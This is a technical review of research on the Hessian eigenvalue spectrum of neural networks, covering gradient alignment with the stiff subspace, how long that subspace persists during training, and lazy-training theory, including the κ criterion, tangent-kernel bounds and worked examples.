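Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images with full-batch gradient descent. At the end of training, the Hessian was extremely singular, with a great many eigenvalues at or near zero. Adding hidden units made it more singular. Sagun and Bottou's follow-up with Evci, Güney and Dauphin, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, separated the influence of the network from that of the data. Adding parameters while keeping the data fixed only scaled the bulk of eigenvalues near zero, whereas changing the data for a network of fixed size, for instance by adding clusters or making them harder to separate, affected only the outliers.

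Computing every eigenvalue is infeasible for larger networks. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) used Hessian-vector products to estimate the density of eigenvalues, with each eigenvalue smoothed into a narrow Gaussian, for networks with over 10 million parameters. The density curve shows how many eigenvalues there are of each size but contains no eigenvectors, so identical curves from two training steps could come from entirely different stiff subspaces.

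*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) found the same division into bulk and outliers in then state-of-the-art image networks, with about as many outliers as classes. Papyan also computed the spectra of the Hessian's two parts separately. The outliers came from the Gauss–Newton part and most of the bulk from the other part.

The bulk changes during training too. Bauer and colleagues followed their twenty-layer CIFAR-10 network using the Fisher information matrix, which under cross-entropy equals the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. As the network learned, moderate eigenvalues became less common and small ones more common, forming a long tail. When they shuffled the labels at random, the network still learned to fit every training label, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common and the smallest less common. A network can therefore fit its training data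 without its bulk shifting toward smaller eigenvalues.

A clear gap between outliers and bulk is common in classifiers but not universal. Liao and Kyrillidis found no such gap in their three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, the same network whose stiff subspace did not stabilise.

### The gradient moves into the stiff subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues plotted alignment for three networks during the early part of training:

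- the fully connected MNIST network with 89,610 parameters;
- a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10;
- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The experiments used plain SGD, with η = 0.1 and mini-batches of 64 for the first two. In all three, alignment started low and soon rose close to 1. Two independent implementations reproduced all the empirical results.

In the MNIST network, the top 20 eigenvectors accounted for 0.20 of the gradient's squared length at step 0. This is some 900 times the share that a random direction would have, which is about 0.0002 (20 divided by 89,610 parameters), though Gur-Ari and colleagues did not regard it as significant. By step 50, after 3,200 images, the share had risen to 0.94. The top ten eigenvectors accounted for 0.93 and the next ten for 0.01.

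Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient seemed to have no preferred direction within the top ten eigenvectors. Marjankowska and colleagues trained a network of the same shape on MNIST, with η = 0.01 and mini-batches of 128, and found that the gradient had larger components along eigenvectors with higher curvature, and small components from about the tenth eigenvector on. They attribute the disagreement to their use of mini-batch gradients, where Gur-Ari and colleagues used the full training set. However, they also compare the average cosine between the gradient and the leading eigenvector with 1/k = 0.1, which is misleading because a gradient spread evenly over ten eigenvectors would have a *squared* cosine of 0.1 with each, and so a cosine of about 0.32. The evidence for a preference is therefore the decline in the gradient's components from one eigenvector to the next, rather than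 a leading cosine above 0.1.

Gur-Ari and colleagues checked a wider range of settings with their proxy, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which takes less compute than alignment. They trained each network for a few epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged the proxy over the last 1,000 steps. If the bulk were exactly flat, alignment would be at least the square of the proxy. The last column shows where they also plotted alignment itself, which does not rely on that assumption.

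| Data | Network and variation | Proxy | Minimum alignment with a flat bulk | Alignment plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No hidden layers | 0.96 | 0.92 | Yes |
| MNIST | Fully connected, softplus activation | 0.96 | 0.92 | Yes |
| MNIST | Fully connected, η = 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | Yes |
| MNIST | Fully connected, batch size 256 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Yes |
| MNIST | Fully connected, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 | Yes |
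| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 | 0.86 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, Adam optimiser | 0.89 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Noisy sine curve | Fully connected, batch size 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | No |

Alignment quickly became high in all six plotted cases, so it does not depend on hidden layers, a step size as large as 0.1 or labels with a learnable pattern. The proxy was also large when the gradient and Hessian were computed on test images, except in networks with random labels. The evidence is weakest for the network with dropout and batch normalisation and for the sine curve, where the proxy is the only evidence.

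### How long the stiff subspace lasts

To measure persistence, Gur-Ari and colleagues took the top ten eigenvectors at each of several reference steps and computed their overlap with the top ten at many later steps. The curves extend much further than the next checkpoint, although Liao and Kyrillidis describe them as comparisons of consecutive checkpoints. For reference steps from about 100 onwards, the overlap remained substantial even over intervals much longer than the training before the reference step. In the MNIST network, 100 steps cover 6,400 images, about a tenth of one epoch.

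They ran the same test on the eigenvectors ranked 11th to 20th, and the overlap fell quickly, even when measured from late reference steps. Both groups come from the same runs, so the parameters had moved equally far, and short steps alone cannot explain why the top ten persisted. But a wide gap in curvature separates the top ten from the rest, whereas the next ten are close in curvature to other eigenvectors and can mix with them after a slight change in the Hessian.

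The number of directions that persist is close to the number of classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues averaged the overlap over intervals of different lengths and plotted it against the subspace's dimension, k. For both the fully connected network and ResNet-18, the average was roughly constant up to nine dimensions and declined steadily from ten. Subspaces of 11 dimensions persisted slightly less well, and those of 15 and 20 much less. If nine directions were perfectly preserved and the others completely replaced, the overlap would fall to 0.9 at k = 10, 0.6 at k = 15 and 0.45 at k = 20.

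Gur-Ari and colleagues altered the MNIST labels to test whether the number of outliers depends on the images or the labels. When they relabelled the digits as even or odd, only two large eigenvalues remained, although the images still fell into ten visual clusters. When they shuffled the ten original labels at random, there were still ten. The number of label categories therefore determined the number of outliers, even when the labels were unrelated to the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they averaged the spectra of 200 networks and found a dip in the density near the 100th eigenvalue. In these experiments they counted large eigenvalues but did not test whether the corresponding directions persisted.

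Individual eigenvectors are less stable than the subspace they span. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw them sometimes rotate quickly within it and sometimes stay almost fixed. In the MNIST network, the leading eigenvector changed visibly over the first 400 steps. Marjankowska and colleagues found that the leading eigenvector turned rapidly at first, at a rate that barely depended on when they started measuring. Later, it turned more slowly the longer the network had trained, a pattern that physicists call ageing in glassy materials. *Hessian Inertia in Neural Networks* (Bao, Bietti and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top eigenvectors tend not to move much during training, and suggests that this inertia is related to feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the data. If so, eigenvectors that persist need not be a sign of lazy training, in which the tangent kernel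 hardly changes.

Fernandez and colleagues measured early stabilisation in their 7,030-parameter tanh network, which they trained on MNIST images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, with η = 0.3 and mini-batches of 500. It reached 95.78% test accuracy after 1,000 steps. Within the first few steps, 0.5% of the Hessian's eigenvalues, about 35 of them, accounted for most of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. The top eigenspaces also stabilised early.

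The smallest subspace in their comparison had about 35 dimensions, over three times the number of classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues had found that persistence was already much weaker at 15 or 20 dimensions. The two experiments differ in activation function, network size, step size and batch size, and it is unclear which difference explains the discrepancy. Chance overlap for 35 dimensions is also higher in the smaller network, at 0.005 with 7,030 parameters, compared with 0.0004 in the network of Gur-Ari and colleagues.

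### Overlap between the start and end of training

The overlap between the Hessian's stiff subspace at step 0 and at the end of training remains poorly measured. Neither Gur-Ari and colleagues nor Fernandez and colleagues reports a number for it. Gur-Ari and colleagues claim only that the subspace persists from about step 100 onward. The leading eigenvector visibly changes before then, which suggests that at least some of the initial structure is lost.

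Fernandez and colleagues come closest to the step-0 comparison, since they plot every pair of measured steps from initialisation to step 250. Their caption is ambiguous about the first few steps. They describe the eigenspaces as relatively stable "after an initial training phase", but also write that, starting from initialisation, the eigenspaces "do not change significantly". Step 250 is two and a half epochs in, a quarter of the way through the training that produced the accuracy quoted above. The plots are evidence that much of the initial eigenspace survives early training in one very small network, but they don't show whether it survives to the end.

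The evidence for overlap between an *early* step and the end of training is stronger. Marjankowska and colleagues compared each of the top three eigenvectors with its own final direction over runs of 100,000 steps. In many cases the cosine reached 0.8 within what they call the first few steps. But they computed eigenvectors only about every 100 steps and smoothed the curves, so their results don't show the overlap at step 0.

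The cosines between early and final eigenvectors also give a lower bound on subspace overlap. If an early eigenvector and its final counterpart have a cosine of 0.8, at least 0.8² = 0.64 of the final eigenvector's squared length lies in the early subspace. If all three pairs reach 0.8, the overlap at k = 3 is at least 0.64, and it may be higher because the eigenvectors can also rotate within the subspace. For comparison, the leading eigenvectors of two separately initialised, untrained networks had an average cosine of 0.0523, whose square is about 0.003. The architecture and data alone therefore do not determine the leading direction at initialisation.

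These comparisons depend on the optimiser. In several SGD runs, the cosine jumped to 1 only at the very end, when the final eigenvector was being compared almost with itself, so the eigenvectors were evidently still turning late in training. The leading eigenvector moved more under Adam, but the subspace may still have been stable, because that eigenvector could have swapped places with others inside it.

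### Language models and wider networks

With one stiff direction per vocabulary token, a language model's stiff subspace would have thousands of dimensions. Measurements on transformers, the architecture that most language models use, have been more limited. *Taming Curvature* (2026) computes the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer and compares the leading eigenvector at successive training steps. The angle between successive eigenvectors was typically below 0.1 radians (about 5.7°), apart from a few spikes. Small turns can cancel or add up, so over a whole run the eigenvector could keep nearly all of its original direction or lose it entirely.

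*Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) compares gradients with the Hessian in a language model with 120 million parameters. The gradient for each weight matrix is itself a matrix, with leading left and right singular vectors. The right singular vectors covered the top Hessian subspaces well, and the left ones did so to some degree. This is evidence that gradients and stiff directions are related in language models too. But the comparison is within one matrix on one mini-batch, so it doesn't measure how the whole gradient aligns with the stiff subspace or how much the early and late Hessians overlap.

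Width matters because theory predicts that very wide networks, with suitably scaled weights, stay close to their linearised models. The most direct test would be to widen one architecture in stages, train each version on the same data and measure how much the stiff subspace at step 0 overlaps with the one at the end. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun widened a network in stages, but they reported the Hessian's eigenvalues after training, not how far its eigenvectors had turned.

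Comparing networks across separate experiments is a poor substitute, because the three networks that Gur-Ari and colleagues followed differ in architecture and data as well as size. Fernandez and colleagues studied networks with up to 11.7 million parameters, but in the larger ones they instead measured the overlap between the top eigenspace and the coordinates of the network's largest weights. This overlap reached about 1,000 times the chance level on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Large weights and stiff directions evidently tend to involve the same parameters, but this measurement compares them only at a single training step.

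### Alignment and the fall in loss

In these measurements, the gradient lies mostly in the stiff subspace while the loss falls, but this does not establish that motion in that subspace causes the fall. Some alignment is expected because the gradient, Jᵀe, and the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, JᵀAJ, both depend on J, the matrix of output derivatives. A direction that strongly changes the outputs on many examples can dominate both, whether or not moving along it produces a lasting reduction in the loss.

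Turning alignment into a share of the loss reduction also requires the curvature. On a quadratic loss, the component of a gradient step along eigenvector vᵢ lowers the loss by

η(vᵢ·g)²(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

Gur-Ari and colleagues' inference from alignment uses only the first factor, η(vᵢ·g)². This is an accurate estimate of the loss reduction along vᵢ when ηλᵢ is small, but it is twice the actual reduction at λᵢ = 1/η. At λᵢ = 2/η, the step doesn't reduce the loss along vᵢ, even if most of the gradient lies in that direction. The stiff subspace may therefore contribute a lot to the loss reduction or almost nothing when alignment is high.

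Marjankowska and colleagues compared the leading eigenvector at a given step with the total change in the parameters over the steps that followed. The cosine could be around 0.1 over a single step, but the alignment did not persist over longer intervals. It lasted longest for the leading eigenvector at initialisation. The alignment may fade because successive steps along a stiff direction partly cancel, or because they add up but motion in other directions grows faster. Deciding between these explanations requires experiments that remove one component of the update and continue training without it.

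## Lazy training: theory and its prediction for the Hessian

Few experiments have measured how much of the stiff subspace survives from step 0 to the end of training. Theory predicts that a clearly separated stiff subspace will survive almost intact if the loss is squared error and training is lazy, meaning that the network stays close to its linearised model. The same theory provides a number, κ, that one can compute before training to judge how lazy the run will be.

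### Comparing the loss with the derivative

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, obtained κ by comparing two effects of a single small gradient step. In their notation, w holds the parameters, h(w) is the vector of the network's outputs on all training examples, and y* holds the targets. The loss is F(w) = ½‖h(w) − y*‖². Dh is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs (J in the earlier formulas), and D²h collects their second derivatives. The norm ‖Dh‖ is the largest factor by which Dh can stretch a vector, and ‖D²h‖ similarly measures how fast Dh changes.

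A step of size η from w₀ changes the loss and the derivative by these relative amounts:

relative fall in F ≈ η‖∇F‖² / F

relative change in Dh ≤ η‖∇F‖·‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖

Training is lazy if the first is much larger than the second, because the loss can then fall a long way before the derivative changes noticeably. Under square loss, the gradient is Dhᵀ(h − y*), whose length is roughly ‖Dh‖·‖h − y*‖. Substituting this and dropping a factor of 2 gives the criterion

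κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

So κ is small when the outputs start near their targets, when they respond strongly to the parameters, or when that response is nearly linear. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training, but a run can also be lazy when κ is large.

The estimate of the gradient's length is also optimistic. It is exact only if the errors lie in the output pattern that responds most strongly to the parameters. Errors in weakly responding patterns produce a shorter gradient, and the parameters have to move further to remove them. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, account for this by asking when a perfect fit to the data exists close to the linearised model's solution. In the worst case, their condition replaces ‖Dh‖² in κ with the square of the smallest singular value of Dh, and requires the result to be at most 1/4.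 If the smallest singular value is a hundredth of the largest, κ must be at most 1/40,000. They show that such a solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it.

### Output scale, initialisation size and width

Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α. Because Dh appears squared in the denominator, the criterion becomes

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

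If the initial output is zero, κ falls in proportion to 1/α. Otherwise αh(w₀) grows with α, and κ levels off above zero. Chizat and colleagues give two ways to make the initial output zero. One subtracts the initial output from the network, which leaves its derivatives unchanged. The other, for a two-layer network, pairs each hidden neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign.

In the bias-free ReLU networks that Vysogorets and colleagues analysed, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α. Doubling the initial weights of a three-layer network of this type divides κ by eight if the initial output is zero.

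The effect of width depends on how the network adds up its neurons. Take a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, h = α(m)·Σφ(θᵢ), where θᵢ holds the parameters of neuron i and φ(θᵢ) is its contribution, with an average of zero at initialisation. As m grows:

- ‖h(w₀)‖ is of order √m·α(m), because the random contributions mostly cancel;
- ‖Dh(w₀)‖² is of order m·α(m)², because every neuron adds its own derivatives;
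- ‖D²h(w₀)‖ is at most of order α(m), because the second derivatives never mix parameters from different neurons.

Putting these into κ gives

κ ≲ 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms are 1/√m, so κ goes to zero as the network widens. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term is 1 at every width. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.02 with the first scaling and 1.01 with the second.

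An upper bound of about 1 doesn't prove that training is not lazy, but the two scalings do differ in how much each neuron must change. To change the output by 1, the neurons' contributions must change by 1/α(m) in total. If 10,000 neurons share this change equally, each contribution changes by 0.01 under 1/√m scaling and by 1 under 1/m scaling. Under 1/m scaling, each neuron therefore has to change substantially however many there are. Chizat and colleagues note that training then approaches the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the whole population of neurons changes.

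Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that rescaling does not explain the behaviour of wide networks. With a zero initial output, multiplying the network by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, which reduces the distance ‖h − y*‖ but leaves the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² unchanged. Widening the network shrinks the ratio instead, while the initial error stays of order 1. In their simplest example, which has m weights, the second derivatives of the output form a diagonal matrix with entries of order 1/√m, while the gradient's length stays of order 1. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, so the total distance from the starting point is of order 1 however wide the network is. The network is lazy because it is almost linear throughout a region of that size. A nonlinear function applied to the final output, or a narrow layer in the middle, destroys this near-linearity.

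The disagreement depends partly on which network one starts from. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, point out that multiplying a network in the mean-field scaling by √m produces the 1/√m scaling, so one can describe width as a choice of α. Liu and colleagues' point still matters for comparisons with practice, where nobody shrinks the targets towards zero. For the Hessian, both ways of making κ small lead to the same prediction.

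### How far training departs from the linearised model

κ comes from a single step. To cover whole runs, Chizat and colleagues analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They apply it to the loss R(αh(w))/α², where R is the loss as a function of the outputs and the factor 1/α² keeps the speed of training comparable as α grows. Their theorems assume that Dh changes smoothly with the parameters, which rules out ReLU activations. The table gives the difference between the network and its linearised model, each trained from the same start.

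| Result | Main further assumptions | Period covered | Difference in outputs | Difference in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.2 | zero initial output | any fixed time T | O(1/α) | O(1/α²) |
| Theorem 2.3 | square loss | time equivalent to K steps | at most K²κ, relative to the initial error | O(1/α²) for fixed K and bounded initial output |
| Theorem 2.4 | strongly convex loss, full-rank Dh, zero initial output | all times | O(1/α) | O(log α/α²) |

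Theorem 2.2 bounds the parameters' movement by O(1/α), so raising α from 100 to 1,000 makes this bound ten times smaller and the bound on the difference between the two paths a hundred times smaller. The theorem covers both cross-entropy and square loss, but the hidden constants can grow exponentially with T.

Theorem 2.3 removes that exponential growth for square loss. It computes κ from the largest values of the derivatives near w₀ rather than their values at w₀. Even so, it guarantees an output difference below 1% of the initial error after 1,000 steps only if κ ≤ 10⁻⁸. Boix-Adserà and Littwin improved the bound to 3Kκ in the same notation, so κ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ is enough. α therefore needs to grow only in proportion to the training time, rather than to its square. They also constructed one-parameter models, of the form h(w) = aw + ½bw², whose error matches the new bound up to a constant factor,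 so any stronger guarantee must use more information about the network.

Theorem 2.4 covers training of any length, at the price of stricter assumptions. The loss R must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every direction. Square loss satisfies this but cross-entropy does not. The parameters must also be able to move the outputs in every direction, so the smallest singular value σ of Dh(w₀)ᵀ has to be positive. For square loss with a zero initial output, the theorem's requirement on α is equivalent to

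κ < (σ/‖Dh(w₀)‖)³ / 32

The distance to the targets then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−σ²t/4). When σ is a hundredth of ‖Dh‖, κ has to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Chizat and colleagues consider the fixed-time bounds informative for large problems with very small singular values, where people usually stop training long before convergence.

### The connection to the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel describes the same process in terms of outputs. Let y = αh(w). Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

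dy/dt = −K(w)∇R(y), where K(w) = Dh(w)Dh(w)ᵀ

The linearised model obeys this equation with K fixed at its initial value, K(w₀). A network therefore trains lazily if its kernel stays close enough to K(w₀) to keep its solution close to the linearised model's. Liu and colleagues show that the kernel is exactly constant only if the model is linear in its parameters.

The infinite-width theorem of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, which holds for any fixed training time, is an example of this. For a smooth two-layer network with m neurons, 1/√m scaling and square loss, Boix-Adserà and Littwin bound the departure from the linearised model after training time T by a constant times T/√m. A network with a million neurons can therefore train ten times longer than one with 10,000 before the bound reaches the same value.

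*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) finds that a large enough α still makes training lazy in deep networks, but that the α needed grows exponentially with depth unless the initialisation is in the "ordered phase". In that phase, the signals from different inputs become more similar with each layer.

### From a nearly constant derivative to a nearly constant stiff subspace

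Chizat and colleagues compare outputs and parameters but do not work out what laziness implies for the stiff subspace. The derivation below combines their bounds with a standard result about eigenvectors and is not a published theorem.

Under square loss, the scaled loss is ‖αh(w) − y*‖²/(2α²). Differentiating twice gives

H = DhᵀDh + (1/α)(αh − y*)·D²h

The first term is the Gauss–Newton part. If the parameters move a distance d, Dh changes by at most a constant times d, and so does DhᵀDh. In lazy training d is O(1/α), so the first term changes by O(1/α). The second term has a factor of 1/α, and the error αh − y* never grows under gradient flow, so this term stays O(1/α). The whole Hessian therefore changes by O(1/α) between the start and end of training. The factor 1/α² in the loss rescales every eigenvalue equally and does not change the eigenvectors.

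The Davis–Kahan theorem turns a small change in a matrix into a small rotation of its eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs a gap between eigenvalues in only one of the two matrices. Taking that matrix to be the initial Hessian H₀, with final Hessian H_T, and converting the principal angles into subspace overlap gives

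overlap ≥ 1 − (2‖H_T − H₀‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁))²

As α grows, the eigenvalue gap in the denominator approaches the corresponding gap in the initial tangent kernel. If the kernel's gap is positive, the loss of overlap is O(1/α²), so increasing α tenfold reduces the upper bound on this loss about a hundredfold.

*Taming Curvature* applies the same reasoning to successive training steps, but this doesn't determine how much the small turns add up to over a full run. In lazy training, the weights move so little in total that the whole run can be treated as one short step, so the same reasoning covers it.

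Suppose that the initial errors lie mostly in the output pattern that responds most strongly to the parameters. The parameters then need to move only about ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖/(α‖Dh‖), and at a perfect fit the Hessian has changed by at most about 3κ relative to its largest eigenvalue. With κ = 0.01 and a gap half as large as that eigenvalue, the overlap is at least 0.986. If the gap is only 5% of the eigenvalue, the bound is negative and gives no guarantee. *The Spectral Neuron* (2026) notes that some matrices attain the inverse-gap bound up to a constant, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on the gap.

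The choice of k therefore matters even for a perfectly lazy network. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is identical for all C outputs and does not couple them, so every eigenvalue occurs C times. Under square loss, the k-th gap is zero unless k is a multiple of C. The bound can guarantee that the subspace of the top C directions is stable, but not that of the top C − 1, because that choice splits a group of equal eigenvalues. Under cross-entropy, adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the initial predictions are uniform, this removes one direction from each group, so the first gap comes after C − 1 eigenvalues.

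Jacot and colleagues come closest to this prediction in their 2019 paper on the Hessian. They prove that, at infinite width and under square loss, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton part stay fixed during training. The largest eigenvalue of the other part vanishes even at initialisation, although the sum of its squared eigenvalues does not. For example, 10,000 eigenvalues of size 0.01 have squares that sum to 1. The Davis–Kahan bound depends on the largest eigenvalue of the change, so having many tiny eigenvalues does not weaken it. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) estimates that these eigenvalues shrink in proportion to 1/√n for networks of width n with one hidden layer, and 1/n for deeper ones.

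These results concern eigenvalues, so they do not by themselves settle the question of overlap. They also depend on the scaling. In the mean-field scaling, Jacot and colleagues find that the second part of the Hessian becomes larger by a factor of √width relative to the Gauss–Newton part, so we have no reason to expect it to vanish.

A network can also become lazy partway through training. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) studies networks that fit the distributions of quarks and gluons inside the proton. In these networks, the kernel first changes and acquires new important eigenvectors, and the lazy regime begins afterwards. If such a network were trained with square loss, the theory would predict high overlap between the stiff subspace at the end of training and the one at a reference step after the change, but not the one at step 0. Gur-Ari and colleagues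 found that the stiff subspace persists from about step 100, which fits this pattern, but they trained mostly with cross-entropy, and persistence can have other causes.

### Why cross-entropy weakens the prediction

Under cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton part JᵀAJ can change even when J does not, because A depends on the network's predictions. With two classes, A gives each example a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of its correct class. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

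The stiff direction can change completely even in an exactly linear model. Suppose two training examples have perpendicular output gradients with squared lengths of 4 and 1, both outputs start at zero, and the loss is the sum of the two cross-entropy penalties. The initial curvatures along the two gradients are 4 × 0.25 = 1 and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, where 0.25 is each example's initial weight, the second derivative of its penalty with respect to its output. Gradient flow fits the first example faster, so its weight also falls faster. At time 100, the curvatures are 0.01008 and 0.01016. The second direction is now slightly stiffer, so the start-to-end overlap at k = 1 is zero, although J has not changed.

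The kernel is also less stable under cross-entropy. With ordinary labels, which give probability 1 to the correct class, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so no finite outputs minimize it. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that, at any finite width, the kernel eventually differs from its infinite-width limit by at least λ₀/(2N²), where N is the number of training examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on them. This bound does not shrink as the network widens.

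Their proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, and training would push every output on the training set towards infinity. That would require some parameters to grow without bound, and the kernel would grow with them, contradicting the assumption. They observed the drift in a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, trained for 10,000 epochs on six points with alternating labels. They also observed it in a network of width 500 trained for 100,000 epochs to separate odd from even MNIST digits.

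This doesn't contradict the fixed-time theorems, because the two results take the limits of width and training time in a different order. A wide enough network stays close to its linearisation for a fixed training time, but a network of fixed width moves away from it if trained for long enough. In supplementary experiments by Lee and colleagues, a network and its linearised model behaved similarly when trained on MNIST with cross-entropy, but the class scores diverged late in training.

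Changing the training loss so that the outputs converge to finite values can restore lazy training. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two changes. One adds a penalty of ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the initial parameters. The other is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability. In both cases, a network of width n stays within about 1/√n of its linearised model throughout training, up to a logarithmic factor. For label smoothing with standard cross-entropy, this bound holds after subtracting the average class score. But A still changes with the predictions, so neither method guarantees that the stiff subspace stays fixed.

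### A two-parameter example

The model h = uv has two parameters and one output. With a target of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Training starts at u = s and v = 0, where the output is zero. The derivative of the output is Dh = (v, u) = (0, s), so ‖Dh‖² = s². The second derivatives form a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, whose norm is 1. The initial error also has size 1, so

κ = 1 × 1 / s² = 1/s²

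The output is homogeneous of degree 2, so making s ten times larger is equivalent to making α a hundred times larger.

The initial Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, s²). Its larger eigenvalue is λ = (s² + √(s⁴ + 4))/2, with an eigenvector in the direction (−1/λ, 1). To find the end of training, note that gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, because u and v change at rates −(uv − 1)v and −(uv − 1)u. At the end uv = 1, and combining this with u² − v² = s² gives u² = λ. The error is now zero, so only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian remains, and its stiff eigenvector lies along (v, u), which is the direction (1/λ, 1). The squared cosine between the two eigenvectors simplifies to

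overlap = s⁴/(s⁴ + 4) = 1/(1 + 4κ²)

For small κ, the overlap falls by about 4κ², which agrees with the O(1/α²) prediction. The table compares two starting points of this kind with a third at (10, 10). With a single output, the tangent kernel is the number u² + v².

| Start (u, v) | κ | End (u, v) | Tangent kernel, start to end | Overlap at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.01 | (10.0005, 0.1) | 100 to 100.02 | 0.9996 |
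| (1, 0) | 1 | (1.27, 0.79) | 1 to 2.24 | 0.2 |
| (10, 10) | 0.495 | (1, 1) | 200 to 2 | 1 |

Starting from (10, 0), training changes the output almost entirely through v, and u hardly moves. The network therefore behaves like the linear function 10v, and the general bound guarantees an overlap of at least 0.998. Starting from (1, 0), both parameters change substantially, the kernel more than doubles, and the bound gives no guarantee. The overlap is 0.2, which is below the chance value of 0.5 for a single direction in a plane.

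When training starts from (1, 0), much of the rotation comes from the part of the Hessian that depends on the error. This part tilts the initial stiff eigenvector about 32° to one side of the v-axis, while the final eigenvector lies 32° to the other side. Using only the Gauss–Newton part at the start and end of training would give an overlap of 0.72. The choice makes little difference for s = 10, where the overlap is 0.9996 with the full Hessian and 0.9999 with the Gauss–Newton part.

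*From Lazy to Rich (2024)* finds the same mechanism in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without nonlinear functions between them. A large enough imbalance between the layers keeps the tangent kernel constant. In the two-parameter model, the imbalance is u² − v² = s², and gradient flow preserves it exactly.

The start at (10, 10) has no imbalance. Its weights are large, but its output has to fall from 100 to 1. The kernel shrinks a hundredfold, so training is far from lazy. The stiff direction still stays exactly on the diagonal, where u and v change together, so the overlap is 1. High overlap between the start and end of training therefore does not prove that training is lazy. To test for laziness, one must also check the kernel or compare the network with its linearised model, as Chizat and colleagues did for image classifiers.

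### Lazy training does not predict alignment

On a fixed quadratic loss, the stiff subspace is perfectly preserved, but the gradient can leave it almost at once. Take curvatures of 100 and 1, with the parameters one unit from the minimum in each direction. Under gradient flow, the two components of the gradient at time t are

100e^(−100t) and e^(−t)

At the start, the stiff direction accounts for 0.9999 of the gradient's squared length. The gradient's stiff and non-stiff components are equal at t ≈ 0.047. By t = 0.1, the stiff component is 0.0045 and the other is 0.905, so the stiff direction's share of the squared length has fallen to about 0.00003. The loss has dropped from 50.5 to 0.41, and the overlap between the initial and current stiff subspaces is still exactly 1.

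A lazy network under square loss behaves the same way in many dimensions. If the loss is summed over examples, the part of the output error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue μ decays as e^(−μt). If that part initially has size c, it contributes μc²e^(−2μt) to the gradient's squared length. The factor μ gives more weight to stiff directions at first, but their contributions soon decay exponentially. The gradient's alignment with the stiff directions eventually falls towards zero, unless the initial error has no component in the softer directions.

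Lazy training with very small steps can therefore explain why the stiff subspace persists, but not the high alignment that Gur-Ari and colleagues measured. Larger steps or mini-batch noise can prevent the stiff component from vanishing, even on a fixed quadratic.

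## Experiments on whether trained networks are lazy

Lazy training can explain a persistent stiff subspace only in networks that train lazily. Some experiments force a network to stay near its linearised model and compare its accuracy with that of a normally trained network. Others train a network normally and measure how much its tangent kernel changes.

### Two-layer networks that learn from a teacher

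Chizat and colleagues first used a task with a known best solution. A fixed two-layer "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons labelled random points on a sphere, and a larger "student" network of the same form learned to reproduce the labels under square loss. They controlled laziness by varying τ, the standard deviation of the student's initial weights. Because the student's initial output was zero, increasing τ had the same effect as increasing the output scale α.

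In two dimensions, with 20 student neurons and 15 training points, both small and large τ led to near-zero training loss. The neurons turned to point along the teacher's three directions when τ was small, but hardly moved when it was large. In 100 dimensions, with 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, the test loss rose with τ and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also recorded the best test loss at any point in training, to rule out late overfitting as the cause of the higher loss.

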